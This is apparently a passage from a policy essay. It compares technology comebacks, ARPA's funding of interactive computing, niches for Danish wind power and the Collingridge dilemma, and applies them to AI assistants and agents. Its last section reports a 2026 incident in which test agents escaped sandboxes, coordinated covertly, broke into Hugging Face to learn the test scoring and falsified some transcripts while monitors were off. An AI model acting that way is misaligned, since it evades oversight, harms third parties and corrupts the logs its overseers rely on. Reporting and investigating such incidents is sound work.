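| Who kept the alternative alive | Makers of milk floats and forklifts, a few small car companies | University groups, Bell Labs |
| What changed outside the field | Batteries for cameras and laptops, rules on air pollution | Graphics chips for games, photographs on the web |
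| Smaller contributions | Early investors in Tesla | CIFAR, the System Development Foundation |
| Large money | Governments, carmakers and battery makers | Technology companies, mostly after 2012 |

Electric cars and neural networks each lacked a component that another industry eventually developed for its own products. Sales of video cameras helped fund lithium-ion batteries, and sales of games consoles helped fund graphics processors. Small funders could not have paid to develop either component, and nobody who funded electric cars in 1970 could reasonably have predicted when a good battery would arrive.

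Small funders mostly paid for people who knew what to do with the component. Sony's battery went on sale 17 years before Tesla delivered its first car in 2008, while Nvidia's software came out only five years before AlexNet. One reason may be that a community of neural network researchers was already looking for faster computers. Cost also mattered, since a student could afford a pair of graphics cards but not a car-sized lithium-ion battery.

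Any one funder's achievement is easy to exaggerate. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, a Swiss group that included Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber used graphics processors to train networks that recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did, so someone would almost certainly have shown the power of large neural networks within a few years even if CIFAR had never funded a meeting. Similarly, China's research programme on electric cars began before Tesla existed. Small funders may have brought the reversals forward and influenced who led them, which can matter a good deal even if they did not cause the reversals.

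Switching to electric cars also took more time and new infrastructure than switching to neural networks. A researcher could replace a rule-based program with a neural network in a few months, using the same computer. Electric cars needed charging points, battery factories and mines, and they are still replacing vehicles bought a decade ago. AI products resemble neural networks more than cars in this respect, although a company that has dismissed the staff who used to do a job would need time to hire and train replacements.

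### Alternatives that never returned

Electric cars and neural networks are famous because they came back, so a theory based on them suffers from survivorship bias. Historians seldom count the technologies that had supporters but never returned. Suppose that 100 technologies lost their markets and 80 of them kept a small group of supporters. If four of those 80 returned, and one of the other 20 did, the chance of recovery was 5% with or without a group. Someone who studied only the five that returned would see that four had supporters, and could wrongly conclude that such groups make recovery more likely.

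Steam cars, the most numerous of the three types in 1900, also got a second chance. When air pollution became a concern in California in the late 1960s, engineers built experimental steam buses, and William Lear, the founder of Learjet, spent millions of dollars of his own money on steam engines. The buses ran more cleanly than diesel buses but burned much more fuel. Steam had supporters, money and a change in public policy, but no outside industry had solved its main technical problem.

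One failed comeback doesn't prove that a missing component is always the deciding factor. A better test would list the competing technologies at some early date, such as every kind of engine on sale in 1900, and follow all of them, including the forgotten ones. Without such a list, the two successful reversals show that recovery is possible but are very weak evidence of how likely it is. A funder who keeps an alternative alive should expect most alternatives to stay defeated.

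### What could reopen the way people work with AI

Changes in cost, reliability, the law and public trust could all reopen the choice between assistants and agents, even if one had become well established, though the changes would not all favour the same one.

A change in cost could quickly reopen the choice between agents and chat assistants. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour needs 30 minutes to fix a bug with a chat assistant. An agent fixes it for $6 in computing charges plus 15 minutes of her time for checking, which saves $9 overall. If the charge rises to $18, the assistant becomes cheaper. The assistant is also cheaper at the original charge if checking takes 25 minutes, because the agent then saves only $5 of her time. But prices can fall again, so a temporary rise would have a lasting effect only if firms used the time to build something better around assistants.

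Greater reliability would mostly help agents. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without error about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%, and checking every step is mostly wasted effort. But a different advance could favour closer supervision. If a model could reliably identify the two steps in 50 where it was likely to be wrong, it could pause for the programmer to decide those two, and she would keep control of the difficult decisions with little effort. A newly discovered weakness that let outsiders take control of agents would also push careful firms back towards assistants.

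The law could change who pays for mistakes. Suppose an unsupervised agent makes one serious error in every 1,000 refunds, each costing $5,000, and a person could catch these errors by checking every refund at $2 each. The errors cost an average of $5 per refund, so checking is worthwhile for society. But the firm saves $2 per refund by not checking if customers bear the losses, and saves $3 by checking only if it is liable. A liability rule would last longer than a price change, provided regulators kept it. California's experience suggests that established firms will try to weaken such a rule, but that it can do some good even after they partly succeed.

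A serious accident would attract the most attention, but its effect on the choice of design is hard to predict. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 both involved light-water reactors. Governments demanded better safety equipment, and some turned away from nuclear power, but the industry did not switch to the gas-cooled or heavy-water designs that had lost to light-water reactors decades earlier. After an accident with an AI agent, firms might add approval steps to the agents they already had, or stop using AI for that job. If Tyre and Orlikowski's pattern holds, they would be willing to reconsider their arrangements for a few months before new routines set in. That is too little time to develop a different way of working from scratch, so an alternative would need to be in use somewhere before the accident.

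## How ARPA funding shaped personal computing

Electric cars and neural networks had to wait for components that other industries developed. Personal computers needed cheaper components too, but the US Defense Department funded the ideas behind them from early on. In 1962 its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research. Fong's *ARPA Does Windows* traces the windows, icons and mouse of the Apple Macintosh and Microsoft Windows back to work that this office funded. If that is right, a fairly small amount of early funding helped determine how billions of people use computers.

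### Two other futures for the computer

In 1960 most computer users relied on batch processing. They handed in a program on punched cards, operators ran the jobs one after another, and a printout came back hours or days later. Computers were too expensive to leave idle while a person thought.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people to work with computers directly. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes a hypothetical commander who tries to direct a battle by batch processing, but the battle is over before he gets his results. He formulates his problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic, which would still need to be simulated.

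Other researchers hoped for machines that would think alone. One program already proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most tasks, but an Air Force study group had estimated that they wouldn't do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. He allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers, which left fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

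In this partnership, people would set the goals, ask the questions, judge the results and handle rare cases. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. In the earlier invoice example, the programmer would choose the due date and the computer would test the repair, much as a closely supervised agent does now. Licklider contrasted this with systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, in which people did only the jobs that had proved too hard to automate.

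His evidence was a log of his own working hours in 1957, a sample of one that he admitted was inadequate. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. If a computer had taken over all of that, he could have worked nearly seven times as fast, or about 1.7 times as fast if it had taken over half.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, had a more ambitious plan. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) proposed to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He saw the computer as half of a system whose other half was human, including language, methods, skills and ways of working together. To show how much a tool affects its user, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made it harder to write with. He expected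 better tools to require new habits, which would then suggest further improvements to the tools. His team would therefore build tools for its own work and use them to build the next ones, an approach he called bootstrapping.

### How modest the money was

Engelbart's first support was small. Engelbart (1986) recalls that a 1959 Air Force grant didn't cover his full-time work, so SRI paid the difference. Many other funders turned him down. Around 1961, one agency told him that Palo Alto, now in the middle of Silicon Valley, was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find staff.

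Licklider became the first head of ARPA's computing office in October 1962 and was funding Engelbart by early 1963. But he made Engelbart work through a distant computer in Santa Monica, and the first year produced little. ARPA then offered more money, though not enough for both a small staff and a computer. Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, unexpectedly provided extra funding, which Engelbart credits with saving the project. Taylor later moved to ARPA and ran its computing office from 1966 to 1969.

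The office itself had much more to spend. The budgets below come from Fong and from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), which also reports how much IBM earned from building 56 computers for SAGE, the American air defence system.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office, first annual budget | $7 million | 1962 |
| ARPA's computing office, annual budget | $15 million | 1965 |
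| Project MAC, interactive computing at MIT | $25 million | 1963–1970 |
| Award for computer graphics at the University of Utah | $5 million | 1966–1969 |
| IBM's income from SAGE | Over $500 million | Several years, to about 1963 |

IBM's income from this one customer could have paid for ARPA's office at its 1965 level for 33 years. Income isn't a research budget, but the comparison shows how small the office was beside the computer industry. Within its own field, the office was enormous. Fong says that its first budget exceeded the computer research budgets of the rest of the government combined. That claim must depend on a narrow definition of research, since the National Research Council puts government investment in computing at $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950. Even so, ARPA could create whole university departments, which a small funder can't do. A small funder is more like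 the Air Force office that gave Engelbart time to write his plan, or Taylor at NASA.

### From a demonstration to the Macintosh

Engelbart invented the mouse in 1964, and his team chose it after comparing it with light pens, joysticks, trackballs and a knee switch. On 9 December 1968 he demonstrated the team's system, NLS, at a computing conference in San Francisco. For 90 minutes he edited text, retrieved documents and planned projects on a huge screen, with live video of colleagues 30 miles away. Engelbart later called the event a gamble and "possibly an outright misuse of research funding", but Fong quotes Butler Lampson, a designer of the Alto, as saying that NLS made a profound impression on many of the people behind that machine.

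The Alto came from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the photocopier company Xerox opened in 1970. Taylor hired many of the staff for its computer science laboratory from groups he had funded at ARPA. About a dozen people came from Engelbart's laboratory, including Bill English, who had done the detailed design of the mouse. By 1973 PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a computer for one person, with a mouse, overlapping windows and a screen that could show a full page as it would print.

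Xerox built nearly 2,000 Altos at more than $16,000 each, or about $30 million in total. That is more than Project MAC received in eight years, which means much of the money behind the graphical interface came later and from a private company. Steve Jobs and his colleagues at Apple saw the Alto in December 1979. Xerox began selling a commercial version, the Star, in 1981, but it failed. Apple released the Lisa, which also failed, in 1983 and the Macintosh in January 1984.

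The Lisa is the best evidence that the Alto changed what other companies built. Apple had started work on it before the visit, planning a text display and no mouse. Afterwards, Apple redesigned it around windows and a mouse. Apple also hired about fifteen people from PARC, including Larry Tesler, who had helped present the Alto.

### What carried the ideas

ARPA's contracts lasted several years, so graduate students could count on funding until they finished their doctorates. Living Internet's *IPTO* reports that each group had a budget thirty to forty times the size of a normal research grant and complete freedom in how to spend it. A programme manager needed approval only from the head of the office and the director of ARPA. The office held annual meetings where its researchers presented and debated results, and separate conferences for students.

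These students may have mattered more than any single invention. According to the National Research Council, ARPA did little to help them continue the same research at other universities, so many applied its methods in new settings. One of them was Alan Kay, who studied computer graphics at Utah, led the work on the Alto's overlapping windows, and later joined Apple. The ideas usually spread through people who had used a working machine rather than through reports alone.

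Time-sharing let more people use computers interactively. A time-shared computer switches among its users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Sharing saved money because a mainframe that cost twice as much had about four times the power. Ten groups with $100,000 each could buy ten small computers, or pool their money for one with about 100 times the power of a small one, which gave each group about ten times as much. Cheap microprocessors later removed this advantage, and most people got their own computers. ARPA had spent a lot of money on an arrangement that didn't last, but it had accustomed a generation of programmers to computers that responded immediately.

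According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, ARPA's director withdrew the office's freedom in the 1970s and pressed for military applications. By then Xerox employed many of the people ARPA had trained.

### The mouse without the method

Engelbart, who is famous for the mouse, wanted trained teams that solved hard problems together. His NLS system came with a keyset, a pad of five keys that the user pressed in combinations with one hand while moving the mouse with the other. It was fast once people had learned it. Xerox's designers assumed instead that users cared about their work and not about the computer, so they tried to make the machine as easy to understand as possible. Hardly any later computers had a keyset.

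The shared part of the plan failed too. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for ARPA's new computer network, the ARPANET, hoping that its users would adopt NLS. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, report that some other research groups saw little need for the centre, while others disagreed about what it should do. Engelbart's team had built a journal in which people could link their messages and documents, and it collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. But nobody outside the laboratory adopted it, partly because simpler electronic mail programs were available.

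The laboratory made its own position worse. Several of its best engineers left for PARC in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 Engelbart made everyone attend weekly discussion groups about the organisation, which brought out complaints about his leadership. Richard Watson, one of his managers, admitted in 1973 that the laboratory often saw users' needs in terms of what NLS could do. SRI transferred NLS to a commercial company in 1977.

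Increasing returns help to explain which of Engelbart's ideas survived. A mouse is useful to the first person in an office who has one, but a shared journal is worth learning only if colleagues write in it, so each of them has a reason to wait for the others. Engelbart needed whole groups to change their habits at once, and a demonstration couldn't make them do it. In 1986 he still wished to hear less about making computers so smart that users wouldn't have to learn anything. Some of his ideas returned in other forms, such as links on the World Wide Web. It is hard to say how much was lost with the rest, because the most committed users of the full system were the people who had built it.

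### Would windows and mice have come anyway?

Much of this work had other sponsors or inventors. The army, navy and air force paid for Sketchpad, the first program for drawing interactively on a screen, before ARPA's office existed. SAGE's engineers had already pioneered the light pen. MIT had a time-sharing system in 1961, designed under a National Science Foundation grant. The Computer History Museum says Ted Nelson, then a student, thought of linked documents independently of Engelbart. In Germany, Telefunken began offering its own mouse in 1968.

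Hardware was probably a tighter limit than ideas. The small computer that Engelbart used in 1963 cost well over $100,000 and had about 98,000 bits of memory. The Alto's screen had half a million dots, at one bit each, so a single screen image would have filled the memories of five such computers.

Ordinary buyers could use a graphical interface only after somebody had designed one and the hardware had become affordable. The Alto had the design in 1973, and Apple sold the Macintosh for $2,495 in 1984, 11 years later. On this simple reckoning, if research had produced the design up to 11 years late, buyers would have waited no longer than they did, and a longer delay would have added only the years beyond 11.

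This estimate is too generous to the sceptics, since engineers spent those eleven years improving the design. Apple's first plan for the Lisa also suggests that companies with no Alto to copy would have kept building text displays into the 1980s. Even with the Macintosh to imitate, Microsoft didn't have a fully working graphical interface until Windows 3.0 in 1990. Without ARPA, graphical interfaces would probably have reached most people some years later, with different details. For example, the desktop with its folders and wastebasket might never have become standard. As with the chat assistant, particular events seem to have affected the general direction less than they affected the date and the companies involved.

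ARPA funded research on machines that would think alone as well as on computers that would help people think, and it wasn't trying to make researchers choose the second. It helped to found Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1962, and MIT's received $1 million through Project MAC. It also supported Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and other leaders of the field. The two kinds of research helped each other. Tesler, for instance, came to PARC from Stanford, where ARPA paid for most of the computing research. Both groups of researchers also needed a computer that responded while they were still sitting at it.

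## Protecting an alternative until it can compete

ARPA's researchers could spend years on windows and mice because nobody expected them to sell anything. A new product loses that freedom when it leaves the laboratory. It is usually crude and expensive at first, while its established rival has had decades of improvement. A niche is a protected setting where such a technology can improve before it must compete in the main market.

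Kemp, Schot and Hoogma's *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998) proposed deliberately creating niches for cleaner technologies in fields such as transport and farming. Their method, strategic niche management, is to set up a protected trial of a promising technology, learn whether the technology is worth having, and then remove the protection in stages.

### What should happen inside a niche

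In *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, a review of the method's first ten years, Schot and Geels explain that the method relies on shared expectations, networks and learning. If a city tries out ten electric buses, for example, the city, the bus company and the battery maker need expectations specific enough for them to know what to work on. Their network should include outsiders with different ideas and people who can commit money from their own organisations. Measuring how far a bus travels on one charge is first-order learning, while questioning an assumption, such as whether every bus has to run all day without a break, is second-order learning.

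Most of the trials that researchers examined had narrow networks, and their organisers treated users as consumers with fixed wishes. Researchers had used the framework only to study past projects, never to run one. Their evidence suggests that disappointing trials often had these weaknesses, but it doesn't show that fixing them would have saved the trials.

In a 2002 book quoted by Schot and Geels, the method's founders, Hoogma and colleagues, also admitted they had been "certainly over-optimistic". The feedback that was meant to carry a technology out of its niche was far weaker than they had expected and took five years or more.

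In 2012 Adrian Smith and Rob Raven described three functions of a niche: shielding, nurturing and empowering. Shielding protects a technology from ordinary competition, for instance with a subsidy. Nurturing covers expectations, networks and learning. Empowering prepares the technology to compete outside the niche. An electric bus can win under the existing rules by becoming cheaper to run than a diesel one, which Smith and Raven call "fit and conform". A city can also change the rules in the electric bus's favour by banning exhaust fumes from its centre, which they call "stretch and transform".

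### Small turbines and large ones

Danish wind power is the best-known niche that worked. In the 1970s a carpenter, Christian Riisager, built a turbine and connected it to the grid. *How disruptive is wind power?* (Karnøe 2012) reports that he asked the local utility for permission only after he saw his meter running backwards and noticed that nothing in the neighbourhood had broken. The existing rules covered only large power stations, so the utilities' association wrote guidelines that let small turbines connect to the grid and sell their electricity at a modest price. Anti-nuclear campaigners supplied much of the political support.

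The United States began developing wind turbines with aerospace companies, and NASA ran a major programme from 1973 to 1988. *Creating Technological Momentum* (Sovacool and Sawin, 2010) compares the American and Danish efforts, and *Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe) gives the American spending.

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Size of turbine | 55 kW for the largest on sale in 1981, nearly 500 kW about a decade later | A federal goal of 3,000 to 5,000 kW, when commercial machines produced about 100 kW |
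| Builders | Makers of farm equipment, small workshops | Mostly aerospace and defence contractors |
| Public research money | About a twentieth of the American total, 1975–1988 | About $486 million, 1974–1992, three quarters of it for large turbines |
| Feedback from users | Owners' association, yearly performance reports, published comparisons from a test station | Few users; one research director said his company's only feedback was lawsuits |
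| Pace | A new turbine model every two or three years | Three years to develop new blades at the national laboratory |

If Denmark spent a twentieth as much as the United States, its research cost no more than about $24 million. The American programme went from 200 kW turbines to 2,000 kW turbines in one step between 1977 and 1979. Danish manufacturers took about ten years to scale up their turbines by a similar factor, and could correct each model's faults before building a larger one. Danish engineers also put reliability ahead of efficiency, while the Americans chose light materials and had trouble with cracked blades.

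The $486 million produced no viable turbine, according to Garud and Karnøe. Danish firms did far better, but estimates differ. Sovacool and Sawin credit them with 45% of the world's turbine capacity by 1990, while *Systemic Innovation in a Distributed Network* (Andersen and Drejer, 2006) reports more than 80% of the world market in the late 1980s. The first figure may count all the turbines standing and the second only new sales.

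Tinkering alone doesn't explain the Danish makers' success, because they had a good design to copy. Wind-Works' *IV. European Experience* describes a three-bladed turbine at Gedser, which the engineer Johannes Juul had built for a utility in the 1950s and which was still standing twenty years later. The blog post *(Wind) Power to the People* (2017) summarises a reply to Garud and Karnøe by Hendry and Harborne, who argue that tinkering mattered early on but that science and large budgets became indispensable later. Today's turbines are bigger than anything NASA built, so the Americans were right that turbines would become very large, though wrong to start with large ones.

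### When the protection ends

California's wind boom is an example of a niche that collapsed. Federal and state tax credits each covered 25% of a wind farm's cost, so a $10 million farm cost its developer $5 million. Between 1981 and 1985, more than 95% of the world's new turbines went up in California. In 1985 the federal credit ended unexpectedly and California cut its own to 10%, so the same farm cost its developer $9 million. Most manufacturers couldn't reduce their costs fast enough and left the market.

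The credits caused problems even before their sudden end because they rewarded developers for building turbines, whether or not the turbines produced much electricity. A lot of money came in, but manufacturers didn't learn enough about what worked. Denmark also subsidized owners, but in return it collected yearly reports on how their turbines performed.

Denmark also withdrew its subsidy gradually, from 30% of the purchase price in 1979 to 10% in 1988 and nothing in 1989, so manufacturers could see roughly how much cheaper their turbines had to become. A turbine priced at $100,000 in 1979 cost the buyer $70,000. For buyers to keep paying that amount, the price had to fall 22% by 1988 and 30% by 1989.

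Danish firms still depended on the American niche. They supplied nearly half of California's wind capacity. Vestas, now one of the world's largest turbine makers, suspended payments to its creditors in 1986 after the California boom ended. A protected home market helped the Danish industry recover, but it didn't protect individual companies.

Later, fitting wind power into the electricity system also required changing the system's rules. A grid must match supply to demand at every moment. If demand is a steady 1,000 MW and wind supplies 2% of it on average, other power stations must supply an extra 20 MW when the wind stops. If wind supplies 50%, they must supply an extra 500 MW, and the grid needs storage, new power lines or customers who can adjust their use. Wind's share of Danish electricity rose from 2% to 15% between 1990 and 2000. Karnøe argues that whether wind looks too expensive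 depends on which kind of grid the analyst assumes. In the 2000s, a new government decided that wind was too expensive, and plans for offshore wind farms stalled until politicians changed their minds.

### Pressure from above and readiness below

The Gedser turbine ran regularly from 1959 to 1967, when oil was cheap, and led to no industry. Turbines of much the same design did lead to one after oil prices jumped in 1973. The same oil shock achieved little in the United States, where the favoured turbines weren't ready. In these cases, success took both a good design and outside pressure.

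Frank Geels described this interaction in 2002 using the multi-level perspective. Niches are the lowest level. Above them is the regime, the established technology with the firms, rules, skills and habits that support it. The landscape, at the top, is everything that niches and the regime cannot change quickly, such as wars, oil prices and population growth. Pressure from the landscape can weaken a regime and open a window for a niche, but the window may close before the niche is ready.

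Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, suggest four signs that a niche technology is ready to compete: its makers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organisations support it, its price and performance are improving and expected to keep improving, and its niches together make up more than 5% of the market.

| Pathway | Pressure | Niche | Result | Example |
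|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate | Not ready | Established organisations change course and survive | Dutch cities replaced cesspools with sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large and sudden | Not ready | The regime breaks down and several newcomers compete | American cities went from horses to cars |
| Technological substitution | Strong | Ready | The newcomer replaces the old technology | British shipping went from sail to steam |
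| Reconfiguration | Builds over time | Ready as an added part | The regime adopts the part, then reorganises around it | American factories adopted electric motors and later mass production |

Steamships show why timing matters. From 1838 the British government paid for steamships to carry mail, although they cost more than sailing ships. Shipbuilders used the business to improve their engines and hulls. By the late 1840s, when famine and revolution sent large numbers of Europeans to America, steamships were good enough to carry them. The Suez Canal, which sailing ships couldn't use, opened in 1869, and steam replaced sail on the oceans over the next twenty years.

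The levels have vague boundaries. A switch from coal to gas is a change of regime to someone studying fuels, but only a change of input to someone studying the whole electricity system. Geels and Schot answer that researchers should define the system before applying the levels. This helps if they define it before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can count almost any change as a transition and any failed technology as one that wasn't ready.

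All four examples are transitions that happened, so they have the same survivorship bias as the comebacks of electric cars and neural networks. They also fit the pathways imperfectly. In American cities, electric trams took over almost at once, rising from 16% of street railways in 1890 to 97% in 1902, before cars displaced them, whereas the pathway assigned to those cities involves a long contest among newcomers. Funders can use the framework as a sensible list of things to check, but not to estimate the odds of success.

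Other critics found too little about people and power in the scheme. In *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways* (2016), Geels, Kern and colleagues responded by reworking the pathways around what the participants do. Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker asked in 2007 who decides which technology deserves protection and who loses if it succeeds, which is harder to answer. Schot and Geels call this a good question. Their reply, that nobody can judge from a neutral position and that too much self-examination leads to paralysis, is weak for anyone whose taxes or job are at stake.

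### Sheltering AI that leaves decisions to people

An AI tool that leaves decisions to its user could need a niche for the same reasons as a small turbine. In the invoice example, a tool that stops to ask about the due date takes longer than an agent that picks one. To fit the existing market, the tool would have to prevent mistakes that cost firms more than the extra time does. A government department could instead change the rules by buying only software that records which choices a person made.

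Three recent efforts protect tools of this kind in different ways. All three build on ordinary language models, unlike research into models that don't act as agents.

The British government's Incubator for AI develops Consult, which sorts the public's replies to a government consultation into themes for officials to check. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, in 2025, to sort more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures. The British government said the themes nearly matched those that officials had found. It estimated that wide use could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, but this forecast comes from the organisation that built the tool. Consult doesn't have to win customers, and it can continue after its first budget ends if departments find it worth running. The team has published the code that finds the themes.

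The Future of Life Foundation, an American charity that helps to start new organisations, ran a twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning in 2025. It paid people to build tools for tasks such as forecasting, checking claims and reaching agreement. Twelve weeks is enough time to build a prototype, but it is far shorter than the five years or more that Hoogma and colleagues found a niche could need. Fellows who wanted to continue had to find other funding or start an organisation.

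Elicit has moved furthest beyond grant funding. It searches research papers and extracts their findings, with supporting quotations so that researchers can judge the evidence themselves. The non-profit laboratory Ought developed it with charitable money and turned it into a separate company in 2023. The company raised $9 million from investors that year and another $22 million in 2025. Like grant funders, investors will tolerate losses for a while, so their money gives Elicit a new kind of protection but doesn't prove that the product can support itself.

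None of these results shows that people make better decisions with the tools, or keep more control over them. To find out, an independent group modeled on Denmark's test station could plant errors in the material, give people different tools and publish how many errors they catch with each. Funders could then require results from such a test, much as Denmark required performance reports from turbine owners.

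Coal power stations improved slowly, so Danish wind turbine manufacturers had a decade to catch up. But general AI models improve so fast that a protected AI product may be out of date before it is finished. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with references. The feature overlaps with much of what Elicit does.

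Suppose a specialised tool would make half as many errors as today's best general model, and the best general model's errors halve every year. If the tool takes 18 months to build, the general model will have matched it six months before release. The tool's makers can avoid this by putting each new general model inside their product, but they will keep a lead only if the product adds something the model lacks, such as a hospital's own rules or a screen that makes the evidence easy to check.

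A funder should therefore be wary of paying for several years of work on making a tool more accurate. Purchasing rules, records of who decided what, and tests of human judgement are likely to stay useful when the model changes. Grants for the tools could run for a few months at a time and be renewed only if people using the tool make better decisions than people using the newest general model alone. If they don't, the funder can stop supporting the tool and keep the test.

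## Acting before the effects are known: the Collingridge dilemma

A city can learn from ten electric buses how far each travels on a charge, but not what happens to the power supply when everyone drives an electric vehicle. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that this ignorance creates a dilemma. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies are still changing and their effects become clear only after people have built them into products and come to rely on them.

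Collingridge called the later difficulty entrenchment, which is close to lock-in. The early difficulty is a problem for anyone hoping to use a window, because a cheap early push helps only if the sponsor knows which technology is better.

### Lead in petrol

One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped fuel from exploding unevenly in the cylinder, which let manufacturers build more powerful engines. Sales of the compound began in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made it. The seller suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated the danger. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but urged further research, and sales resumed in 1926.

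The government didn't fund that research. For decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. They call the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem".

Meanwhile, refineries and engines adapted to lead. If cars last 14 years and all new ones can run without lead, half the cars on the road will still need leaded petrol after seven years, so filling stations will have to sell both fuels. American stations began selling unleaded petrol widely in 1974, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

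Everyone could see that the workers had died. Researchers took about fifty years to establish what much smaller doses did to children.

### Choosing decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge also proposed a remedy, which people who cite the dilemma often omit. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he preferred decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, cost little to correct and do limited damage in the meantime. He called the cost of correcting a mistake its "control cost". He also wanted society to keep several technologies available, so that it would not depend on any one.

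Some warning signs are visible before anyone knows what the harm will be. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle. Small, flexible units avoid these problems but give up economies of scale.

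Suppose a hospital can buy one large computer system that will save it $100,000 if all goes well, or several small ones that will save $80,000. If the large system is a mistake, the hospital takes five years to notice, loses $20,000 a year and then pays $50,000 to replace it, for a total loss of $150,000. If the small systems are a mistake, it notices within six months, loses $10,000 and pays $5,000 to replace them. The large system is better on average only if the chance of a mistake is below about 13%, and few buyers could reasonably be that confident early in a technology's life.

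Collingridge also described how planners can talk themselves into inflexible choices. Electricity planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built large power stations. Customers then used the extra supply, which made the forecasts look right. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by designing its training, tools and prices around agents, then taking heavy use of agents as proof that customers had already wanted them.

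### Assistants and agents compared

Chat assistants have an advantage on most of Collingridge's criteria, but not on all of them.

| Criterion | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a mistake | Short if the user reads the reply carefully, otherwise possibly very long | Often after the action, but a complete log makes the mistake easier to trace |
| Cost of correcting it | Low before anyone uses the reply, high once people have copied it to places nobody recorded | Low for files with saved versions, high for payments and sent messages |
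| Damage in the meantime | Limited by how fast the user works | Potentially large, unless the harness limits what the agent can do |
| Ease of returning to older methods | Fairly high while users still do much of the work | Low if the staff who knew the work have left |

In the invoice example, an agent might choose the wrong due date and send 2,000 invoices overnight. The next morning, the firm could use the agent's log to find all 2,000 and send corrections, though some customers might already have acted on the wrong date. If programmers in several departments had pasted code with the same mistake from a chat assistant, fewer invoices might go out before someone noticed, but nobody would have a list of the affected programs.

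An agent that keeps a full log and can process at most 50 invoices before review could therefore be easier to correct than a chat assistant whose users are in a hurry. This advantage depends on the log being accurate and on a person or program checking it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' products. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

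METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how a program would score the test. The attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

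OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. The dates below come from its summary and the longer technical report it published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to similar activity, but they advise that the test can continue |
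| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI repairs the store and restarts its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

About eight weeks passed between the late May sighting and the July shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

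Records of the agents' reasoning existed throughout, but OpenAI's automated monitors for that reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates, now that it knows what to look for, that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Logs are much less useful for correcting mistakes if agents can alter them, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

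METR's evidence also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Few small funders could pay for a new frontier model, but many could pay three investigators. Getting access is harder, and in this case it depended on OpenAI's invitation.

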